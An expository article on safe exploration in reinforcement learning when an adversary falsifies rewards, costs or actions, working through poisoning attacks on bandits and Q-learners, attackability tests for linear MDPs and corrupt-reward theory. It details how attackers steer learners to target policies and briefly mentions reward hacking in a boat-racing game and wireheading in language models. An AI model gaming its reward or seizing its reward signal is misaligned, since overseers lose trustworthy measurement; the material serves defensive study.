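# Safe exploration when an adversary tampers with the feedback

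## Learning by trial when someone falsifies the results

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. It tries an action, reads a signal about how well and how safely it went, and adjusts. Researchers in safe exploration study how to keep harm within a set limit while the agent tries unfamiliar actions. Researchers in poisoning study what an opponent can do by deliberately falsifying the signals or data from which the agent learns. Both problems arise when an agent learns while operating and someone else has an interest in what it learns. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives click fraud in online advertising and fake ratings in recommender systems as examples. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues,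 2026) mentions training on an untrusted simulator, because whoever runs the simulator can tamper with its rewards.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an RL task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. For example, suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a dock to a shelf. The dock is a state with two actions, taking the wide corridor or taking the narrow one. The wide corridor always brings the robot to the shelf and earns a reward of 0.6. The narrow one is quicker and earns 1, but on one trip in ten the robot scrapes a rack. Each trip is an episode, after which the robot starts again at the dock. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random, and the value of a policy is its average total reward per episode.

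If the robot knew these numbers, it could work out its best policy without moving. But it starts without them and observes the reward only for the corridor it takes, so it has to explore. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how an ordinary RL agent explores at random and takes undesired actions several times before it learns to avoid them. A more efficient rule is optimism: choose the action whose value could still be the highest given the data. After fifty trips down the wide corridor and one down the narrow, the robot knows little about the narrow one, so an optimistic robot tries it again even if the single reading was mediocre. As readings accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the robot settles on a corridor.

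### Regret, cost and violation

Regret measures the price of this learning. It is how much less true reward the learner earned than the best policy in a stated comparison class:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_t} \right)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy the learner used in episode $t$, $\pi^*$ is the comparison policy, and $V_r$ is value measured in reward. Theorists look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. For example, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ comes to 100 over $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, or 0.01 per round.

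The reward doesn't account for scraped racks, so a constrained MDP adds a second signal, the cost, whose total must not exceed a limit $b$. Suppose each scrape costs 1 and the limit allows an average of 0.05 scrapes per trip. The narrow corridor averages 0.1, so the robot may not always take it. The best permitted policy takes it on a random half of the trips, for an average cost of 0.05 and an average reward of 0.8. A robot that always takes the safer wide corridor has a regret of 200 after 1,000 trips.

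There are two ways to count breaches of the limit. Let the robot take the narrow corridor for 100 trips and the wide one for the next 100. Its expected cost lies 0.05 above the limit on each trip of the first half and 0.05 below it on each trip of the second, and a plain sum comes to zero. Positive constraint violation gives no credit for rounds spent under the limit:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(0,\; V_c^{\pi_t} - b\right)$$

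where $V_c$ is expected total cost. By this count the robot's violation is 5. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, defend the stricter count with the case of a self-driving car: avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash.

Regret bounds of the same order can mean quite different things, depending on which policy the learner is compared with. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if the costs may change arbitrarily from round to round, no learner can keep both regret and violation sublinear against the best policy that respects the limit on average over all rounds. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, use a weaker benchmark, the best policy that respects the limit in every single episode. Against it, they keep regret and positive violation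 to the order of the square root of the number of episodes. The 2024 work by Stradi and colleagues keeps the stronger benchmark, which can perform arbitrarily better, but its bounds grow with the amount of change in the environment.

### What "safe exploration" has meant

Much of safe RL research requires only the final policy to be safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish safe exploration by its requirement that every intermediate policy be safe too. Researchers have defined "safe" in several ways.

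The most common meaning of safety is the constrained MDP's limit on expected cost, applied to each policy the learner executes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this meaning and warns that it does not keep every run under the limit. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how far a single run can exceed it. The agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and stop. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and stops. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left each time with probability 5/6. Its damage averages 5, but about one run in six ends with damage of 10 or more.

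A stricter reading imposes the limit in every round. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations of the safety constraint. Some require the agent to meet the limit with certainty at each step, and one lets the limit vary over time, as a speed limit does during a drive. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a limit of zero where an unsafe state means a wrecked machine or a road accident, because any positive limit permits some accidents and assumes an arbitrary level of acceptable risk.

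Other researchers define safety as staying within a set of states that the agent knows to be safe from the start, though the set may grow. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the agent visits a new state only if the data so far indicate that it is safe and safe routes lead there and back. Yang and colleagues allow a state-action pair only if every outcome possible under their uncertain model stays within the set. They add that the task is almost impossible without any prior knowledge, because the agent could learn about danger only by running into it. Some assumption of continuity is also necessary, so that readings inside the set carry information about what lies just outside.

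In conservative exploration, a learner is safe if it never does significantly worse than a baseline policy already in use. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the learner cannot guarantee it will never do worse at all, because exploring may take it to a state the baseline would not have reached, and returning to the baseline's actions does not undo that. Most methods of this kind follow the baseline early to build up a margin, then use that margin to experiment later. This permits some bad episodes, so *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in each episode.

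All of these definitions depend on readings that somebody could falsify. An expected-cost limit relies on untampered cost signals, a growing safe set on untampered readings near its edge, and a baseline rule on untampered rewards.

### What the opponent can do

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes four points in each step where an attacker can intervene: when the environment enters a state, when the agent observes it, when the agent acts, and when the reward arrives. If the agent learns from people, an attacker can also tamper with demonstrations (recordings of someone doing the task) and preferences (judgements about which of two attempts was better).

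| What the opponent alters | In the warehouse | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A narrow-corridor trip earns 1 and the robot reads 0 | The reading |
| Cost reading | The robot scrapes a rack and its contact sensor stays silent | The reading |
| Observation | The robot faces the narrow corridor and its camera shows the wide one | The reading |
| Demonstration | A doctored recording shows a skilled driver taking a bad route | The reading |
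| Preference | The supervisor prefers trip A and the robot reads B | The reading |
| Action | The robot steers left and its wheels turn right | The world |
| State or transitions | Someone shoves a crate into the wide corridor | The world |

Poisoning usually takes place during training, while an attack at deployment typically distorts what a finished policy observes so that it picks a harmful action. Systems that keep learning in use can also be poisoned after deployment. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies models that adapt to a new task from recent experience, and its attacker falsifies rewards after training has ended.

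A weak adversary fixes its corruption before seeing the learner's current action, while a strong one chooses it afterwards. The order matters because many learners give extra weight to readings from actions they seldom take. If the robot takes the narrow corridor on one trip in a hundred, it may count each reading from there a hundredfold to compensate. Di and Gu explain that a weak adversary gains nothing from this, because the large weight applies so rarely that the two effects cancel on average. A strong adversary waits for the rare trip and corrupts the heavily weighted reading.

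An adversary is adaptive if its tampering or behaviour depends on what the learner has done so far. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an adaptive adversary that chooses each round's corruption based on the history up to the previous round. An adaptive adversary can still be weak if it sees the whole history but must commit before the learner's next move.

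McMahan and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a reward. An attacker that wants to cause general damage earns the negative of the reward the victim receives. One that wants the victim to follow a chosen policy earns a point each time the victim's action matches that policy, such as when the robot takes the corridor past a thief's hiding place.

The last item is the corruption budget, $C$, the total tampering allowed to the attacker. Authors define it differently, often using the same letter, so a bound in terms of $C$ is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Di and Gu add up the sizes of the changes, so a hundred rewards shifted by 0.01 use up one unit. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) counts falsified readings of any size, because a single huge outlier can make methods built for a summed budget fail. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement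 Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) counts flipped preference labels. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) counts whole episodes, in which the adversary may choose both the rewards and the transitions.

### False readings and changed worlds

Suppose the robot reads a reward of 0 after a trip down the narrow corridor. If someone has blocked the corridor with a crate, the reading is true and the robot should stop going there. If someone has falsified the log, the corridor is as useful as before and the robot should ignore the reading. The robot can't tell from the 0 alone which case it is in.

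In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish true reward from observed reward and measure regret only in true reward. The two can differ even without an attacker. They cite an agent in a boat-racing game that got high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) handles tampering in the same way. The learner sees the falsified numbers, but they don't count toward its score. The choice of score affects regret less when there is little tampering. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that regret in true rewards and regret in corrupted rewards differ by at most $2C$, where $C$ is the total tampering budget, because tampering can shift the learner's total reward and the comparison policy's total reward by at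 most $C$ each.

In work on changing environments, $C$ has a different meaning. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how far the real constraints drift from a fixed reference, and nobody falsifies the learner's feedback. Nobody falsifies it in Yu and colleagues' work either, where the learner sees the true loss and cost functions after every episode. Neither paper's guarantees directly cover an opponent who silences a contact sensor, even though both titles contain the word "adversarial". A changing environment and falsified feedback can also occur together. Di and Gu let one adversary choose the true rewards and then falsify the readings of them. They show that the problem of falsified readings does not reduce to that of adversarially chosen rewards, because the falsification depends on the action taken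 and the score ignores the falsification.

### Why exploration is exposed

A learner that explores must act on few readings, and those readings determine what it tries next. Suppose a simple robot, with no cost limit, tries each corridor four times and then keeps to the one with the better average. If an opponent reports 0 for all four trips through the narrow corridor, the robot settles on the wide one and never collects the readings that would correct the mistake. The tampering summed to only 4, but the robot loses 0.4 on each remaining trip, or nearly 400 over a run of 1,000. More generally, Lykouris and colleagues point out that corruption concentrated in the first episodes does irrevocable damage to standard algorithms, which rely on those episodes for exploration. Optimism offers little protection, since a few false readings are enough to make a good action look as though it has no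 potential left.

Safety signals are even sparser. The robot has about a two-in-three chance of making four narrow trips without a scrape, so an opponent who wants the corridor to look harmless may have nothing to hide, or at most a scrape or two. A learner that gradually expands its safe set is similarly vulnerable at the boundary, where a false reading can lead it to step outside. More data may later reveal the error, but the robot will already have hit the rack.

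### Five views on staying safe

Researchers have proposed five ways to cope with falsified feedback. Some researchers give the learner several sources of feedback, chosen so that the attacker cannot tamper with them all. Others accept that false readings will get through and prove that the damage grows only in proportion to the amount of tampering. Methods based on constrained MDPs enforce the safety limit throughout learning, even when this reduces reward. Robust planning picks the policy that does best against the worst opponent in a specified class. In security games, a defender commits to a plan and an attacker responds in pursuit of its own goals, so the defender chooses the plan with those goals in mind.

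## What an attacker who watches the learner can achieve

In most research on attacks, the attacker tries to make the agent settle on a policy of the attacker's choosing, called the target policy, with as little tampering as possible. An attack is considered efficient if the total tampering grows sublinearly. Many standard learners are vulnerable to efficient attacks, particularly from an attacker who can see what the learner is doing.

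### An optimistic learner and a few false rewards

The simplest setting has no states, only a repeated choice between actions, and researchers call it a multi-armed bandit. Take the robot's two corridors again and leave out the cost limit. The narrow corridor earns 1, the wide one earns 0.6, and the attacker wants the robot in the wide one. Suppose the robot follows UCB (upper confidence bound), the standard optimistic rule. Before trip $t$ it computes an index for each corridor $a$ and takes the corridor with the higher index:

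$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward the robot has read in corridor $a$, and $n_a$ is the number of trips it has made there. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with each trip down the corridor and grows slowly with $t$, so the robot occasionally rechecks a corridor that looks bad.

Without tampering, the robot takes the wide corridor on fewer than 100 of its first 10,000 trips. If the attacker reports 0 after every narrow trip, the robot returns to the narrow corridor only when the bonus there outweighs the wide corridor's apparent lead of 0.6. This happens about 45 times in 10,000 trips and about 100 times in 100 million. Each false report changes a reward of 1 to 0, so these counts also equal the total amount of tampering. The robot loses nearly 4,000 in reward over the shorter run and about 40 million over the longer one.

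If nothing limits the size of a false reading, one may be enough. Suppose the attacker reports −5 after the first narrow trip, a change of 6. The robot then stays away for more than six million trips, because the bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ takes that long to make up the difference. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) proves that a strong adversary can make UCB choose a worse action in all but a sublinear number of rounds, with total tampering of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. It also gives the first lower bound on the total tampering such an attack needs.

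*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows the same pattern in simulations. Under attack, a UCB learner chose the worse of two actions in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack. Most of the tampering came near the start, and the total amount grew slowly afterwards. An ε-greedy learner, which usually takes the action with the best average reward and otherwise picks at random, chose the worse action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without.

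These attacks exploit the fact that an efficient learner, one with sublinear regret, soon stops taking actions that look bad. An attacker who tampers only when the learner departs from the target policy therefore needs to tamper less and less often. For example, suppose a learner's regret, measured in the rewards it observes, is 1,000 over a million rounds, and each departure appears to lose it at least 0.1 in reward. The learner can depart at most 10,000 times, so the attacker tampers in at most 1% of rounds.

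### How large each false reward must be

When a task has states, a false reward also distorts the value of the states that lead to it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect for Q-learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight in this total by a factor $\gamma < 1$. The attacker may shift every reward up or down by at most $\Delta$, with no limit on the total change.

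Adding $\Delta$ to every reward raises each entry in the table by $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack can push the entries further than this from their true values in the long run, provided the learner keeps visiting every state and action and its step sizes shrink suitably. To reverse the learner's preference between two actions, the attacker can at most lower the better one by this amount and raise the other by the same. A true gap of $g$ between them therefore survives if

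$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

If this holds for the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the learner ends up with the truly best policy despite the attack. A second threshold, which may be higher, depends on the target policy. It uses the largest gap between the best action and the attacker's preferred one. Below this threshold, the attacker cannot keep the target policy in place, but the learner may not settle on the best policy.

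Conversely, an attack is sure to succeed if $\Delta$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)g/2$, where $g$ is the largest such gap in the states the attacker cares about. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 19 times the level below which the attack must fail. Zhang and colleagues apply the thresholds to a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end, where each move gives a reward of $-0.1$ and the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. Attacks must fail when $\Delta$ is below 0.0069 and can succeed when it is above 0.132. The theorems don't settle what happens between these values, but simulated attacks succeeded at 0.1, so the upper threshold is not tight. Zhang and colleagues also note that designers can make a task harder to poison by choosing rewards that put a wide gap between the best action and the rest.

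### What watching adds

A non-adaptive attacker in this setting fixes one false reward for each state and action without looking at the learner's estimates, while an adaptive attacker sees the learner's whole table of estimates at every step. Zhang and colleagues compare the two by counting the steps on which the learner's table does not match the target policy, which measures time rather than the amount of tampering.

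A non-adaptive attacker has trouble getting the learner to the states where it needs to change the learner's behaviour. In the chain, the target policy sends the learner right everywhere except at the left end, so the learner reaches that end only through a run of random moves. If it moves at random one time in ten, each extra state multiplies the expected time to get there by nearly twenty. An adaptive attacker can use false rewards to draw the learner to the left end, change its behaviour there, and then do the same in the states to the right.

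Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid-like worlds the adaptive attack takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. The proof assumes that the attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm, and that the limit $\Delta$ is high enough never to restrict the attack. The bound on steps grows exponentially with the number of target states, so it stays polynomial only if that number grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states.

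The theory is weaker for non-adaptive attacks. The general theorem gives only an upper limit on how long they take, which can be exponential in the number of states, so it does not rule out a faster non-adaptive attack. The evidence that none exists comes from the chain and from simulations. On chains of 3 to 12 states, attack time grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack found and linearly for adaptive attacks.

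Watching also helps less when each change must be small. In tests at equal limits, adaptive attacks were far faster than non-adaptive ones when each change could be as large as 1, but no better when the limit was 0.1. On the five-state chain, a non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 took 9,430 steps and an adaptive attack with a limit of 1 took about 30, but the adaptive attack had the advantage of a larger limit as well as of watching the learner. A good adaptive attack was also hard to find automatically. An attacker that used RL to learn a strategy from scratch never enforced every target action in any of four experiments, although it did well when it started from the hand-designed strategy.

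### Changing rewards, actions or both

Whether an attack can work also depends on the range of rewards the learner will accept. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who sits between the learner and the environment, sees the full history and can alter actions, rewards or both. Without an attack, the learner's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. The attack succeeds if the target policy looks strictly best in every state and at every step. The attacker may tamper only when the learner departs from the target policy, because tampering with the target actions would mean tampering in nearly every episode.

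Their counterexample for rewards between 0 and 1 is small enough to work through. Suppose a robot operates in two rooms, A and B, for two steps per episode, and may start in either:

- In room A, staying earns 0.25 and moving to B earns 1.
- In room B, staying earns 0.6 and moving to A earns 1.

The attacker wants the robot to always stay where it is. From room A, this earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A robot that moves to B and then stays there earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker reports 0 for the move, the lowest reward it can report. The attacker isn't allowed to change the reward for staying in B, because staying is the target action. So it can't make the target policy look best by changing only the rewards.

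If the attacker could break the restriction, it could report 0.35 instead of 0.25 for staying in A. The target policy would then look better from A, at 0.7 against 0.6, but the attacker would have to alter the feedback by a total of 0.2 in every episode that starts there, or 200,000 over a million such episodes.

Changing actions alone fails here too. When the robot tries to leave room A, the attacker can make it stay, but the robot then earns the same 0.5 as before. Trying to leave therefore looks as good as staying, and the attack works only if trying to leave looks worse.

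When the robot tries to move, an attacker with both powers makes it stay and reports a reward of 0, so staying looks better. Rangi and colleagues prove that this combination can impose any target policy, without prior knowledge of the environment, if every average reward is above zero. The total tampering required is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, measured as the summed size of the reward changes plus the number of altered actions. No attack can succeed against every such learner with tampering of a lower order, because at least one corruption-robust algorithm would still keep its regret sublinear.

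If rewards have no fixed range, the attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone. In the example, the attacker reports −0.2 for the move to room B, which makes the detour worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 for staying. Rangi and colleagues prove that such attacks can impose any target policy with an attack cost of order $\sqrt{T}$, provided the attacker knows some interval that contains the average rewards. A learner that rejects rewards outside the legal range therefore blocks some attacks, but not the combined attack, which stays within it.

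The negative result for altering actions alone applies only to some tasks. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows when such attacks work. The attacker replaces each unwanted action with the worst one available, so the learner attributes the bad outcome to the action it chose. The amount of tampering is sublinear if the learner's regret is, and if every state offers an action worse than the target behaviour. The two results do not conflict, because Room A violates that second condition, since staying is already the worst action there. Luo and colleagues allow continuous actions and accept any behaviour within a set distance of the target. Their attack also worked in experiments against three widely used deep RL algorithms.

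### Which linear tasks an attacker can poison

The room example shows that some tasks resist some attacks, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a general test for such resistance in linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which each pair has its own feature. When pairs share features, a false reward for one pair also shifts the learner's estimates for others.

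For instance, suppose a robot can drive at a slow, medium or fast speed, and knows that reward follows a straight line in speed. An attacker cannot make it prefer medium, because if slow looks worse than medium, fast must look better than medium. Changing the feedback so that reward appears to fall as speed rises would make the robot prefer slow.

The test looks for false reward parameters $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ the largest possible lead $\epsilon$ over every other action:

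$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad
& Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \epsilon + Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) \ \text{ for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s),\\
& \langle \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\theta^\dagger_h\rangle = \langle \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\theta_h\rangle,\\
& \|\theta^\dagger_h\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\theta_h$ stands for the true reward parameters, and the first two conditions apply at each step $h$ and in each state $s$ that the target policy visits. The first condition puts the target action ahead of the other actions by $\epsilon$. The second keeps the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the feedback when the learner takes that action. The third limits the size of the false parameters. With finitely many states and actions, standard optimisation software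 can solve the problem.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that a task is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^* > 0$. A task is attackable if, for every learner with sublinear regret, some attack with sublinear total tampering makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a sublinear number of episodes. For the robot with three speeds, the best lead the attacker can give medium is 0, so the task is not attackable for that target. For the two rooms, they obtain $\epsilon^* = 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so this task is not attackable either. If every episode began in room A, however, the target policy would never visit room B, so the attacker could falsify the reward for staying in B and the attack would work.

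One direction of the proof uses the counting argument from the bandit case. If $\epsilon^* > 0$, the attacker reports the false rewards whenever the learner departs from the target policy. Each departure adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the learner's regret under these rewards, so the number of departures is at most that regret divided by $\epsilon^*$. Each departure requires a bounded amount of tampering, so the total amount stays sublinear.

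To prove the other direction, it is enough to find one learner that no attack can control with little total tampering. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that estimates values by regularised least squares. Suppose an attack with little total tampering made it follow the target policy almost always. The learner would then observe the rewards of the target actions so often that the tampering with them averaged out to nothing, and its estimates for those actions would approach the truth. It would also have to rate every other action no higher than the target actions. Its estimates would then define false rewards that satisfy all the conditions with a lead of at least zero, which is impossible if $\epsilon^* < 0$.

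"Tight" needs two qualifications. First, the learner in the proof uses stronger regularisation than the usual LSVI-UCB, which raises its regret to order $T^{3/4}$. Second, at exactly $\epsilon^* = 0$, the argument covers only attackers who reshape rewards in the form the test allows.

The test assumes an attacker who knows the environment. An attacker who has to estimate the environment can still succeed with total tampering of order $T^{3/4}$, but only under more assumptions, including a particular type of optimistic learner and enough data on the relevant states. If that attacker's procedure fails, a different attack on the task may still work.

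### How well the test predicts attacks

Few realistic tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to produce approximate linear descriptions of four standard simulated tasks. Training involves randomness, so repeated runs on the same task gave different descriptions, some of which the test classed as attackable and others as resistant. For each task, they collected a hundred attackable and a hundred resistant descriptions and attacked them all for up to 20,000 episodes.

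The target behaviours were plainly wrong: the Half-Cheetah robot running backwards, the MountainCar car climbing the wrong hill, the pendulum stopping at 90 degrees, and the FrozenLake agent missing its goal. The two measures of success were whether the attacker's total tampering fell below a straight line fitted to the early part of the run, and whether the agent adopted the target behaviour. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the outcome matched the prediction.

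| Task | Classed attackable: tampering slowed | Classed attackable: behaviour adopted | Classed resistant: tampering did not slow | Classed resistant: behaviour not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were good but not safe to rely on, because in 7% to 12% of the cases classed as resistant, the agent ended up with the behaviour the attacker wanted. The figures also don't measure how common resistance is, because the experimenters reran training with hand-tuned settings until they had enough cases of each kind.

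Another experiment on artificial linear MDPs measured how errors in the inputs affect the test. With heavy noise in the reward parameters, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of cases where $\epsilon^*$ was clearly positive or clearly negative, but in only 60% of cases where it was near zero. Noise in the transition probabilities changed no verdicts, but noise in the features often did, even at low levels. This is a serious weakness in practice because a neural network has to learn the features.

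### What structural resistance protects

Resistance to attack depends on both the task and the learner's description of it, so a negative $\epsilon^*$ does not mean that the task protects every learner. A robot that treats slow, medium and fast as three unrelated actions also has sublinear regret, but an attacker can steer it to medium by reporting 0 for the other two. The robot that uses the straight line resists this attack because no straight line fits the false rewards. In the experiments, the same simulated task was attackable after one training run and resistant after another.

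It also holds for only one target policy at a time. An attacker who can't make the robot prefer medium may settle for slow. A designer would have to list the harmful policies and run the test on each. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that target policies which visit different states need separate calculations. Resistance also doesn't rule out an attack that uses more tampering. In the two rooms, an attacker willing to tamper with the feedback by 0.2 per episode succeeds.

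An attacker may not care which policy the learner ends up with. Zhang and colleagues attacked a neural network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart, aiming only to make it perform as badly as possible. Their attacker, itself trained by RL, ruined the network's performance much faster than a simple attack that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. A proof that limited tampering cannot impose a given policy does not cover this kind of sabotage, nor does it limit the harm the agent does while the attacker is trying to impose that policy.

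## Feedback the attacker cannot wholly control

Everitt and colleagues proved that if any reading may be false in any way, no learning rule can reliably recover the true rewards, however much data it collects. On this view, a safe learner needs either some feedback that an attacker cannot alter or enough separate sources that the attacker cannot alter most of them.

### True rewards and observed rewards

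Everitt and colleagues work with a corrupt-reward MDP, which is an ordinary MDP plus a corruption function. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent observes there:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

$C_s$ may leave the reward unchanged in most states, but it changes the reward in corrupt states. In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward, so in that state $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. The agent knows the class of worlds it might be in, but not the true rewards or the corruption function. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret, measured in true reward, across the worlds in that class.

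The model also covers wireheading, where an agent interferes with how its own reward is measured. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this from exploiting a badly designed reward. Better reward design can fix a bad reward, but the paper's remedy for wireheading is an architecture that prevents agents from gaining control of their reward signals.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

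Suppose the warehouse robot reads a reward of 1 in the narrow corridor and 0.6 in the wide one. These readings may be true, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.4, with a sensor that shows one minus the true reward. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it always takes the narrow corridor, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.4 per trip in the second. If it chooses by coin toss, it loses 0.2 per trip on average in either world. No rule keeps the average loss below 0.2 in both.

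The general proof has the same form:

1. Take any world and replace each true reward $\dot R(s)$ with $1-\dot R(s)$. Adjust the corruption function so that the readings stay the same. If the class contains every reward function and every corruption function, it also contains this mirror world.
2. The agent gets the same readings in both worlds, so it acts with the same probabilities. If it earns $G$ over $T$ rounds in the original, it earns $T-G$ in the mirror world.
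3. Let $M$ be the most that any policy can earn in the original world and $m$ the least. The most that any policy can earn in the mirror world is then $T-m$.
4. The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to a fixed amount:

$$(M-G) + \big((T-m)-(T-G)\big) = M-m$$

5. At least one of the two regrets is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more. Now start from the world where $M-m$ is largest. There, $M-m$ is the greatest regret that any policy could suffer anywhere in the class, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

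The argument holds however long the agent learns and however it processes its data. But it requires a class wide enough to contain the mirror worlds, so knowledge that rules some of them out can make learning possible again.

Knowing which kind of error the feedback can contain may not be enough to correct it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study language models that learn from an automatic checker, which rewards each answer it accepts. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer but may accept wrong ones. Suppose it accepts answers A and B, and only one of them is correct. The complete training record is the same whichever one that is. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using this record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking a loss of correct answers.

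The mirror argument also works when only some readings are false, though the two worlds are then closer together. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an attacker replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reward readings, and constructs two tasks that produce identical readings but whose optimal values differ by order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

Random errors are easier to handle than an attacker's. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a checker that, with probability $p$, reverses all its verdicts on a group of answers. If the checker's tests determine all the rewards in the group, these reversals multiply the average learning signal by $1-2p$. With $p = 0.3$, the signal shrinks to 0.4 times its original size but keeps its direction. According to the paper, this result depends on its particular corruption rule and does not extend to faulty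 checkers in general. An attacker can choose which answers to misjudge, so the errors need not average out.

### Why expecting corruption is not enough

The agent may need to do more than distrust its readings. A Bayesian agent could assign a probability to each possible world, update these probabilities as readings arrive, and maximise its expected true reward. It would have no reason to stand in the shower if it thought the reading there was false.

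Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent can still do almost as badly as possible, even when its task should be easy because it can reach every state and stay there, high rewards are common, and only a few states are corrupt. For example, suppose a robot can work in any of ten bays, where it reads rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and it knows that at most two readings are false. Once it has visited every bay, it can learn nothing more, so it settles on the bay that looks best under its initial beliefs, say the one that reads 1.0. But that bay's true reward could be 0.1, and the true reward of the bay that reads 0.1 could be 1. In that case, the robot gets 0.9 less in every round than it would in the best bay. With $n$ bays, the loss per round is $1-1/n$.

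An agent with different initial beliefs might settle on another bay, but the same construction works against that choice unless its beliefs leave it exactly indifferent between its top options. An ordinary RL agent that maximises observed reward has the same worst-case loss.

The Bayesian agent does as well as possible on average over the worlds it considers likely. That standard is reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker who knows the agent's beliefs can choose the world in which those beliefs cause it to make mistakes.

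### Reading a state's reward from elsewhere

In ordinary RL, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupt state shows an inflated reward, the agent has no other reading to check it against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can read the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. They assume that corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it takes the reading, not on the state the reading describes.

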